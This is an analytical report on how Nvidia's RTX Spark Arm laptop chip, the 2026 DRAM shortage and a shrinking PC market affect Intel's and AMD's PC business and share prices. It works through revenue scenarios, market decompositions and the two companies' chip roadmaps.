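The Bloomberg Intelligence analysts Sobhani and Hernandez Tejada, who expected Nvidia to take significant share quickly, would presumably consider 3 million machines too low. There is a reasonable case for their forecast. The largest Windows PC makers already sell RTX Spark laptops, Nvidia can use the native programs developed during Qualcomm's years on Windows on Arm, and it can afford to sell cheaper chips at a small profit to gain share.

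PC buyers can also change suppliers fast. AMD's share of x86 PC chips rose by about 5.5 percentage points in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The same gain would put Nvidia's chips in over 13 million PCs a year. However, AMD had two advantages that Nvidia lacks: its chips run every x86 program without emulation, and Intel couldn't make enough laptop chips to defend its share. Qualcomm, whose position was more like Nvidia's, had the big PC makers' support in 2024 and still won few buyers.

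Investors' reaction in June suggests that they expected an outcome closer to the analysts' forecast than to the basic scenario. Intel lost $27 billion in market value on launch day, which is equivalent to losing about $2.2 billion of profit a year if investors want an 8% return. If each dollar of lost revenue reduces profit by 60 cents, Intel would have to lose $3.7 billion of revenue a year, or 11% of its client revenue, for profit to fall that much. If 70% of RTX Spark machines again each replace the sale of a $150 Intel chip, that would take about 35 million RTX Spark machines a year, or one for every seven x86 PC processors sold now.

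That is a lot to expect from a chip that nobody had tested, though Nvidia's Vera server processor and ordinary volatility probably account for part of the $27 billion.

### What reduced PC sales in 2026

*英特尔暴跌！Q4指引远逊预期* (2026), a Chinese report on Intel's results by 全天候科技, attributes the PC slump to a shortage of DRAM, the working memory used in both PCs and AI data centers. The data centers need so much DRAM that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can't supply everyone. Prices have risen, PC makers have passed the cost on, and people are putting off buying new computers. The AI boom is therefore hurting Intel's PC business while bringing Intel orders for server chips.

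The slump worsened during the year. Counterpoint Research found that global PC shipments fell 4% in the second quarter (Wheatley, *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance*, 2026). Research firms put the third-quarter fall at 21% to 22.4% (EconoTimes, *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown*, 2026).

Chip sales held up much better that quarter. Jon Peddie Research counted 6.5% fewer client processors than a year earlier. Intel's client revenue fell 5% and AMD's PC revenue rose 7%, so their combined PC revenue fell about 2%.

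The likely explanation is that PC makers bought chips they didn't use. Suppose they bought 100 chips and shipped 100 PCs in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, by these percentages, they bought 93.5 chips but shipped about 79 PCs, which leaves 14 or 15 chips in stock. The counts come from different firms, so the exact surplus is uncertain. But a surplus would explain the fall of more than 20% in client processor shipments that McCarron expects for the fourth quarter, because PC makers would use up their stock before ordering more.

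Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said the pressure had grown late in the quarter and that customers had changed how they buy. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said "sell-through", or sales to the people who use the PCs, had also slowed late in the quarter. Su said AMD was keeping its sales to PC makers and distributors in line with sell-through to avoid a buildup of unsold chips.

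Intel expects the PC market to shrink by 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027, according to *Intel Plunges 25% as Weak Outlook and PC Slump Overshadow Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026). The market would then be 21% smaller than in 2025 (0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79). AMD is also planning for the market to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, though Su expects AMD to do better than the market.

The memory shortage may help RTX Spark's market share even if it hurts its sales. PC makers that are short of memory prefer to put what they have into expensive laptops, and a buyer with $2,599 to spend is less likely to be put off by a price increase than one with $600. But an RTX Spark laptop with 128 GB uses as much memory as eight ordinary laptops with 16 GB each, so Nvidia's best machines are the hardest to keep affordable.

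#### The explosion in Israel

An explosion at Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat on 14 October killed two workers and seriously injured a third, according to *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast* (Hsiao, 2026). The plant stopped for about two weeks. Zinsner expects the accident to reduce revenue by about $300 million in the fourth quarter and by a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027. It will also lower Intel's fourth-quarter gross margin by about two percentage points.

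The accident mainly affects servers. The plant uses an older manufacturing process, Intel 7, mostly for data-center chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million* reported delays to Xeon shipments. The $600 million cost is therefore almost no indication of demand for Intel laptops.

#### Comparing the sizes

| What happened or might happen | Effect on Intel's revenue |
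|---|---|
| Client revenue came in below analysts' forecasts, third quarter of 2026 | $0.9 billion in one quarter |
| Explosion at Kiryat Gat | $0.6 billion over two quarters |
| PC market shrinks by 10% in 2027 | about $3.2 billion in a year |
| RTX Spark, basic scenario | about $0.5 billion in a year |

全天候科技 reported that analysts had expected $8.98 billion in third-quarter revenue from Intel's client group, which took in $8.1 billion. The quarter ended on 26 September (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026), almost three weeks before RTX Spark laptops went on sale. Even in the basic scenario, Intel would lose only about $130 million a quarter, so RTX Spark can't account for much of the $0.9 billion shortfall.

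The third row assumes that Intel's client revenue falls in line with the market. It could fall less if buyers of cheap PCs drop out first, because the remaining buyers choose more expensive chips. It could also fall more if AMD keeps gaining share.

### Intel's share-price fall in October

Intel published its third-quarter results after the market closed on 29 October. They were better than analysts had expected, with adjusted earnings of 52 cents a share. But Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, well below the roughly $17 billion analysts had expected.

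As in June, the reported size of the fall depends on the time of day, and it ranges from 16% to over 30%.

| When | Price | Change from the close on 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Close on 29 October | $92.07 | – |
| After hours on 29 October | – | −16% to −22% |
| Before the open on 30 October | $68.85 | −25% |
| Late on 30 October | – | more than −30% |
| Close on 3 November | about $61 | about −34% |

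Martin reported the 16%, EconoTimes cited 20% from CNBC, and Wheatley reported more than 22%. Few people trade after hours, so a few orders can move the price several points. None of these figures therefore shows what most investors thought. Moadel reported the premarket price from the next morning.

The figure for late on 30 October comes from a Russian report, ServerNews' *Акции Intel обрушились более чем на 30 %* (2026), which may be unreliable because it wrongly dates the end of Intel's quarter to June. But Intel closed on 3 November 57% below its June record of $140.94, or at about $61. Its shares must therefore have lost around a third of their value within three trading days, so a fall of over 30% on the first day is plausible.

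When Intel's share price fell from $92.07 to about $61, the company lost some $160 billion in market value, around six times its loss on the day Nvidia unveiled RTX Spark.

#### Working out the cause

The middle of Intel's forecast range was $15.5 billion, $1.5 billion less than analysts had expected. The explosion accounted for only $0.3 billion of that shortfall, and PCs probably accounted for most of the other $1.2 billion. If client revenue fell by a fifth from the third quarter, in line with McCarron's warning about shipments, Intel would lose $1.6 billion in revenue. Growth in server sales would then have to offset part of that drop.

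Martin says analysts had expected $15.61 billion, but that figure is probably a mistake. Wheatley, Moadel and 全天候科技 all give figures of about $17 billion, and Martin's would put Intel's forecast less than 1% below expectations, which would hardly have caused a fall of this size.

Other companies' share prices help show what investors were worried about. Before the open on 30 October, Dell was down 13%, AMD 10% and Nvidia 3%, according to Moadel. A fund of chip companies' shares was down 7%. The abnormal returns below use that fund as the benchmark and assume a sensitivity of 1.

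- Intel: −25% − (−7%) = −18%
- AMD: −10% − (−7%) = −3%
- Nvidia: −3% − (−7%) = +4%

Dell's fall is evidence against reading the three results as a sign that investors expected Nvidia to take sales from Intel and AMD. Dell sells PCs with all three companies' chips, so it would lose little if customers merely switched from one to another, but a great deal if they stopped buying PCs or if memory became too expensive. In June, when the news was about Nvidia's new chip, Dell's shares rose 11%. Nvidia probably held up better in October because it earns little from PCs.

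The October fall of 25% was also too large to be ordinary volatility, since it was more than four times Intel's typical daily move of 5.6%. June's fall was smaller than a typical daily move.

AMD's results on 3 November gave investors more reason to treat the two companies differently. AMD reported record revenue and forecast faster growth, even though Su, like Intel, warned about the PC market. Because PC chips made up only 22% of its revenue, AMD could grow quickly through a PC slump. Intel's data-center revenue rose 78%, its fastest growth in 15 years, but its total revenue was still about to fall quarter over quarter.

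### Early evidence on RTX Spark sales

Forecasts of RTX Spark sales appeared months before the laptops did. Sohail (2026), in *MacBook Neo Racked Up More Than 10% Of RTX Spark’s Two-Year Shipment*, compared a forecast of RTX Spark's sales over its first two years with sales of the MacBook Neo, a very popular Apple laptop. The Neo's sales reached more than 10% of that forecast in just over three months. At the same pace, they would reach at least 75% in two years.

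The estimate therefore implies that RTX Spark will sell about as fast as one of Apple's hits, or somewhat faster. That looks ambitious for a laptop that starts at $2,599. The forecast dates from early June, before Nvidia's partners announced prices, and it may be based on cheaper versions arriving within the two years.

Company accounts from the autumn cover too little of the sales period to settle the question. Nvidia's third quarter ended in late October, just over a week after the laptops went on sale. Nvidia also records revenue when it ships chips to a PC maker, so any RTX Spark revenue in that quarter mostly reflects launch stock. HP and Dell end their quarters around the end of October, so their results include about two weeks of laptop sales and no desktop sales.

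The first useful quarters will be those that run from November to January, which the companies should report in late February. Even then, a statement that demand is "strong" or that a model has sold out will mean little without a number, because a PC maker that ordered only 5,000 laptops can sell out in a weekend.

Repeat orders are better evidence of demand than launch shipments. Suppose PC makers buy 600,000 RTX Spark chips for the launch. Nvidia's launch revenue would be the same however many machines the PC makers then sold. If they sold 250,000 by the end of January, they would have 350,000 chips or finished machines left and would order very few chips in the spring. If they sold 550,000, they would have to reorder at once.

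Shop prices are an earlier hint. Late-November discounts are normal for any laptop, but if RTX Spark models are still much cheaper in January than at launch while memory prices keep rising, shops probably have too many in stock.

### Telling lost share from a shrinking market

Intel's PC revenue will probably fall sharply in the fourth quarter, the same quarter in which RTX Spark went on sale. To see how much of the fall is due to Nvidia, it helps to split Intel's sales into parts:

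Intel's PC chips = Windows PC processors sold × x86 share × Intel's share of x86

Suppose quarterly sales of Windows PC processors fall from 60 million to 48 million over a year. Arm's share doubles from 2% to 4%, so the x86 share falls from 98% to 96%. Intel's share of x86 sales stays at 70%.

1. Intel sells 60 million × 98% × 70% = 41.2 million chips in the first quarter.
2. A year later it sells 48 million × 96% × 70% = 32.3 million, so it has lost 8.9 million.
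3. If only the market had shrunk, Intel would have sold 48 million × 98% × 70% = 32.9 million. The smaller market therefore accounts for 8.2 million of the loss.
4. The remaining 0.7 million went to Arm, and some of those chips would be Qualcomm's.

In this example, Arm's share doubles, but Arm accounts for only 8% of Intel's loss. A reporter could truthfully write that Intel's PC sales had fallen by more than a fifth and that Arm's share had doubled, and most readers would wrongly conclude that Arm caused most of the fall.

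The last factor in the formula separates Nvidia's effect on Intel from AMD's. In the third quarter of 2026, Intel's client revenue fell while AMD's grew, which suggests that Intel lost business to AMD or had to accept lower prices. If Nvidia were the cause, AMD would probably have suffered too, especially in expensive laptops.

A higher average price can keep revenue up for a while even as unit sales fall. If Intel sells 10% fewer chips but its average price rises 12% because the cheapest laptops have disappeared, its revenue grows by about 1% (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008). Nvidia competes in expensive laptops, so buyers switching to RTX Spark would lower Intel's average price. Expensive models should make up more of the market during a memory shortage, so a falling average price at that time would be a warning sign for Intel even if its unit sales looked healthy.

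If HP's and Dell's revenue from expensive Windows laptops holds steady for two or three quarters while Intel and AMD both report lower sales of expensive laptop chips, those buyers have probably moved to Nvidia. One quarter isn't enough, because PC makers may still be using up chips they bought in the summer.

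## Judging Intel's and AMD's answers

In December 2026, AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, on sale since early 2025, was the only x86 chip that came close to RTX Spark's combination of memory and graphics. Intel had no equivalent, and its best candidate, a chip it is developing with Nvidia, reportedly won't appear before 2028.

### What Intel said in June

Intel's executives were friendly about RTX Spark. The day after the keynote, Lip-Bu Tan said he took a long-term view and didn't see rivals in the industry, according to Savov. He said of Nvidia, "they're an investor — we're delighted to have them". AFP (2026) reported that Alex Katouzian, who runs Intel's PC business, called the new chip "a good thing".

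Nish Neelalojanan, a senior director of product management for Intel's PC chips, was more candid. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns it has 'a healthy dose of paranoia'*, he praised Nvidia's products, admitted to the paranoia, and named software compatibility and a potentially high price as weaknesses of RTX Spark. Tech Times' *Computex 2026* (2026) reported that he was particularly concerned about games whose anti-cheat software wouldn't run.

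Tan was unlikely to attack Nvidia, an Intel shareholder, and anyone who sells x86 chips will bring up Arm's compatibility problems. But Neelalojanan's two points could be checked, and both were still true in October. Anti-cheat software was still the main gap, and the cheapest laptop with Nvidia's chip cost $2,599. Both points may soon be out of date, since game publishers are adding support and Nvidia has promised cheaper versions.

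The PC chips Intel promoted that week were aimed at other markets. Its Arc G3 is for handheld gaming PCs, a market AMD dominates. Its Wildcat Lake chip is in Dell's new XPS 13, which competes with the inexpensive MacBook Neo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Computex 2026 Day Zero Wrap-Up* (2026).

### Four questions for each answer

Designing a PC processor takes years, so nothing Intel or AMD sold in 2026 can have been a response to the June announcement. A more useful question is whether a buyer could choose one of their chips instead of RTX Spark.

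1. Can people buy it? A chip that PC makers are still testing doesn't keep anyone from buying an RTX Spark laptop today.
2. What does a complete PC cost? The price of the processor alone is misleading, because RTX Spark includes the graphics.
3. Does it match the memory and graphics? The full version of RTX Spark supports 128 GB of unified memory, at 273 GB per second.
4. Can the company spare the factory capacity? Chipmakers cut chips from silicon discs called wafers. Suppose one wafer yields 300 laptop chips at $200 each, or 60 server chips at $2,000 each. The laptop chips bring in $60,000 and the server chips $120,000. While server customers are buying everything available, each wafer of laptop chips costs the company $60,000 in lost revenue.

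| | On sale? | Price of a PC | Memory and graphics | Factory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Panther Lake | Since January 2026 | Many below $2,599 | Well short | Intel is giving some up for server chips |
| Intel Nova Lake | No | Unknown | Slower memory | Shares a process with server chips |
| Intel and Nvidia's joint chip | No, reportedly 2028 | Unknown | Could match | Unknown |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Since 2025 | Somewhat below Nvidia's | Similar memory, slower graphics | Competes with AMD's server chips |

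The capacity question applies to Nvidia too. TSMC makes both RTX Spark and Nvidia's newest data-center chips on its 3-nanometer generation of processes. The data-center chips earn far more per wafer than a laptop chip could, so Nvidia would give up a lot of money by making tens of millions of cheap PC chips. This might delay the cheaper versions of RTX Spark, which Intel and AMD have most reason to fear.

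### Intel's own chips

Panther Lake, sold as Core Ultra Series 3, is Intel's current laptop chip. The first laptops with it went on sale on 27 January 2026, according to Intel's *CES 2026*. It is easy to buy and often cheap, but its 128-bit memory connection is half as wide as RTX Spark's. With the fastest memory it supports, its bandwidth is 128 × 9.6 / 8 = 154 GB per second. That would limit the 35 GB language model from the earlier example to 4.4 tokens a second, compared with 7.8 on RTX Spark.

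In its release, Intel says the Core Ultra X9 388H is up to 60% faster than its older Core Ultra 9 288V at tasks that use many cores. The new chip has 16 cores to the old one's 8, so a large gain is unsurprising. The comparison also doesn't show how either chip would perform against Nvidia's.

Intel is now making fewer of these chips. On 29 October its finance chief said Intel would take Panther Lake capacity offline to build more server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms Nova Lake will use advanced 18A-P node*. Martin reported that Tan's "immediate priority" is supplying Xeon server chips.

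In the short run this may do Intel little harm. Intel forecast a 20% fall in client sales from the third quarter to the fourth (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*), so it would have had laptop chips to spare. The danger comes when PC demand recovers. Intel ran short of laptop chips in 2025, and AMD benefited. If it runs short again in late 2027, PC makers could turn to Nvidia as well. Intel raised $20 billion by selling new stock in August and is spending it on more capacity, but new production lines take a long time to set up.

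#### Nova Lake

Nova Lake, Intel's next generation, will have up to 52 cores in its desktop versions, according to 3DM's *放弃台积电* (2026). It will be the first Intel PC chip made with the 18A-P process. HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel Nova Lake* (2026) says this process gives either 9% more speed or 18% lower power use than Panther Lake's process. A chip that used 40 watts could do the same work on about 33, or run 9% faster at 40, but not both.

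3DM also reports that Intel wanted TSMC to make 60% to 70% of Nova Lake's main computing parts but has since moved most of that work to its own factories. The move helps Intel fill those factories. But Intel's Xeon 7 server chips, due in 2027, also use 18A-P, so the two products will compete for the same production lines.

More cores don't do much for large AI models. A typical desktop has a 128-bit memory connection. With memory running at 8 billion bits per second per line, it would deliver 128 GB per second, less than half of RTX Spark's bandwidth. A graphics card helps only if the model fits in its memory.

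Nova Lake looks more like an answer to AMD. PCWPlus' *Az Intel a Nova Lake-kel térne vissza a felsőkategóriás asztali CPU-k közé* describes it as Intel's attempt to fill the gap at the top of its desktop range. Jakobi's *Intel Nova Lake-S* reports a leak suggesting that Intel may also sell a second desktop series that works with older DDR4 memory. That would help people who can't afford new memory, and it has little to do with Nvidia.

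#### How a roadmap claim misleads

In January 2026 Tan told investors that Nova Lake was "coming at the end of 2026", according to Overclock3D's *Intel CEO confirms next-gen “Nova Lake” CPU launch plans* (2026). Roach (2026) reported in *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4* that Intel was still saying on 1 December that the chips were "arriving soon", and that a full reveal was likely at the CES trade show in January.

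Leaked plans suggest that Intel's Nova Lake chips could launch months apart, so a single launch date can mislead. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Core Ultra 400 'Nova Lake' launch schedule leaks out* puts mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first chips in the first quarter of 2027. Club386's *Intel won’t launch its 52-core Nova Lake CPUs until mid-2027* says those first chips will have 28 cores, and that the models with the most cores could arrive as late as September 2027. Anyone relying on Intel's January promise would have expected to compare a 52-core chip with RTX Spark at Christmas 2026. They may have to wait another nine months, and Nvidia could have something newer by then.

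In October Tan nevertheless described Nova Lake as "ahead of schedule". TweakTown's *Intel's next-gen Nova Lake-S desktop CPUs reportedly delayed until CES 2027* attributed a delay to the memory market. If Intel revised its schedule at that point, Tan may have been right about the new schedule, even if the chip missed its original date.

Tan also expects Nova Lake to have twice as many design wins as Panther Lake at launch. PCWPlus points out that this doesn't mean twice the sales, because a design win is only a PC maker's plan to build a model around the chip. Intel would sell 10 million chips if 200 models sold 50,000 units each, but only 8 million if 400 models sold 20,000 each. Some of the increase may also come from counting desktops, since Panther Lake is mainly a laptop chip.

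The same standard applies to Nvidia's plans. In June, Nvidia disclosed a roadmap of three RTX Spark generations, of which buyers so far have only the first. It plans to use faster LPDDR6 memory in future ones. Tech Times interpreted the roadmap as a way to reassure PC makers that Nvidia wouldn't give up after one attempt.

### Nvidia's stake in Intel

Under the September 2025 agreement, Nvidia would buy $5 billion of Intel stock at $23.28 a share, or about 215 million shares, equal to 4.3% of Intel's outstanding shares in April 2026. Intel would build custom x86 processors for Nvidia's data-center systems, and build and sell PC chips that combine its x86 cores with Nvidia's RTX graphics. The agreement didn't require Nvidia to have its own chips made in Intel's factories.

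Nvidia's investment in Intel has done well. At Intel's closing price of about $61 on 3 November, its 215 million shares were worth $13 billion. But a stake of this size gives Nvidia almost no reason to protect Intel's PC sales. In the basic scenario from the previous section, RTX Spark costs Intel $315 million of profit a year, and Nvidia's 4.3% share of that loss is about $13.5 million. Nvidia would make that up by earning $4.50 on each of 3 million RTX Spark chips.

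TechSpot's *Intel CPUs with Nvidia RTX integrated graphics* relays a report by the journalist Erdi Özüağ that Intel is aiming to launch its joint PC chip with Nvidia in the first quarter of 2028. Liang (2026), in *Intel-Nvidia co-developed PC processor to reportedly debut at CES 2028*, adds that the chip is now on Intel's internal roadmap. Both articles rest on the same report, so they aren't independent confirmation. If the date is right, RTX Spark will have had the market to itself for more than a year.

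On paper, this is Intel's strongest answer. It would run x86 programs and drivers without emulation, and its Nvidia graphics should bring CUDA to a single-chip x86 laptop. Its price, memory capacity and memory speed are unknown, and a narrow memory bus would remove much of the benefit for AI.

#### Is Nvidia hedging, or will the joint chip come second?

Nvidia may want to sell graphics to every PC buyer, whichever instruction set they prefer. When Nvidia and Intel announced their agreement, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's Arm plans would continue, so Intel knew it was dealing with a future competitor. Nvidia may also become a bigger customer of Intel's. *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in July that Intel was set to help make Feynman, a future generation of Nvidia graphics processors, but this was not a confirmed order.

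A worse possibility for Intel is that Nvidia will favor RTX Spark, which it doesn't have to share, over their joint chip. It would have reason to if, for example, it earned $400 on each RTX Spark chip and $200 on the graphics part of each joint chip.

- If 30% of the people who buy the joint chip would otherwise have bought RTX Spark, 100 joint chips earn Nvidia $20,000 and cost it $12,000 in lost RTX Spark profit. It gains $8,000.
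- If 60% would have bought RTX Spark, the lost profit is $24,000, and Nvidia would have been better off without the joint chip.

The break-even point in this example is 50%. (It would be lower if some of the other buyers would have chosen an Intel laptop with a separate Nvidia graphics chip, because Nvidia earns money on those already.)

Which reading is right therefore depends partly on software. As long as many people can't or won't leave x86, the joint chip will mostly reach buyers whom RTX Spark can't. As Windows on Arm improves, the two chips will compete more for the same buyers, and Nvidia will have less reason to give Intel its best graphics.

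Nvidia's behavior so far fits hedging better, since it invested a substantial sum and the project is apparently continuing. But Intel's roadmap doesn't show how many engineers Nvidia has assigned to the work. The joint chip's specifications will be better evidence. If its graphics are older than those in the same year's RTX Spark, or its memory limit is much lower, Nvidia has probably given its own chip priority.

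Huang's resignation on 12 November adds a new uncertainty. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and the company said its board expects customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue "without interruption". The analyst Nick Patience agrees that little will change for customers in the short term, but describes Huang as the company's chief strategist and dealmaker, roles that don't pass easily to someone else. The Intel partnership and RTX Spark were both Huang's projects, and a permanent successor could reconsider either.

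### AMD's large-memory chips

AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 does best on the four questions. It comes close to RTX Spark's memory for a somewhat lower price, but its graphics are slower and it lacks CUDA.

AMD also sells the chip in its own small desktop, the Ryzen AI Halo, which competes more directly with DGX Spark than with a Surface or ProArt laptop. Aiming at AI developers makes sense because they write the software that AMD's graphics processors lack, but it does little for someone who wants a laptop.

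AMD's Threadripper Halo is easy to confuse with it. *This is about as close as you can get to a personal* (Kelly, 2026) describes the Threadripper Halo as a workstation with a 96-core processor and two data-center graphics cards, with room for four. AMD says the Threadripper Halo has 3.4 times the total memory of Nvidia's DGX Station, another large workstation. Neither machine affects the competition for laptop buyers.

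#### What Lisa Su's "data center first" means for PCs

In November, Su called AMD a "data center first" company and warned of weak PC sales in 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD was a lot of people's last hope*. Many gamers took this to mean AMD was leaving them. Hunt (2026), in *AMD's CEO called it a "data center first company"*, interprets the remark more mildly, as Su telling investors where AMD makes its money. That fits AMD's third-quarter accounts, in which data centers brought in 64% of revenue, up from 47% a year earlier, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*.

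Su also said AMD had secured the wafers, packaging and memory it needs to grow. That growth may not increase the supply of PC chips, because AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027. Suppose AMD uses 100 wafers now, half for data centers and half for PCs. If it gets 150 next year but needs twice as many for data centers, it still has only 50 for PCs.

AMD plans to bring its next processor cores, Zen 6, to servers before desktops. Silva's *Intel confirms Nova Lake CPUs will launch on desktop before data centre* reports that Intel's Robert Hallock contrasted this with Intel's plan to launch on desktops first. Launch order is a poor guide to how many chips a company will make, and Intel is the one taking laptop capacity offline, so the contrast is weak evidence that Intel is more committed to PCs. AMD's roadmap lists its Zen 6 laptop chips, code-named Medusa, for 2027, but their dates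 and specifications are open to the same doubts as Nova Lake's.

#### An Arm chip from AMD

When Reuters revealed Nvidia's PC project in 2023, it also reported that AMD was planning Arm-based PC chips, which could go on sale as early as 2025. None went on sale that year. AMD could probably build such a chip, since it sold an Arm server processor in 2016.

For now AMD has good reason to hold off on an Arm chip. Such a chip would give up AMD's clearest advantage over Nvidia, that every Windows program and driver already works, and it would still lack CUDA. The plan is more valuable as insurance in case Windows buyers move to Arm in large numbers. AMD could then follow them more easily than Intel, which has to keep its own factories busy.

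### Keeping x86 consistent

Intel and AMD formed the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group in October 2024 to make their versions of x86 more alike. Its founding members include Microsoft, Dell, HP and Lenovo, all of which now sell RTX Spark laptops. Intel and AMD created the group before Nvidia's announcement, in response to competition from Arm in general.

It addresses a real problem. Intel developed AVX-512, a successor to AVX2, and then dropped it from its mainstream PC chips, while AMD added it. Developers who used AVX-512 needed a second version of their code for most Intel PCs, so many didn't use it. By October 2025 the two companies had agreed on a common successor, AVX10, along with ACE, a standard for the matrix multiplication that AI models rely on. They also agreed on a way to catch certain memory errors that attackers exploit.

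This should gradually make x86 cheaper to develop for. If people replace a fifth of all PCs each year, a feature in every new x86 chip from 2027 would take two and a half years to reach half of all PCs. Faster matrix multiplication also can't speed up the slow memory in most x86 laptops.

As a side effect, the new instructions could keep some programs from running on Windows on Arm. As happened with AVX, a program that required AVX10 wouldn't run on RTX Spark until Microsoft added AVX10 support to Prism. Most developers will avoid requiring AVX10, though, because such a program wouldn't run on their customers' older Intel and AMD PCs either.
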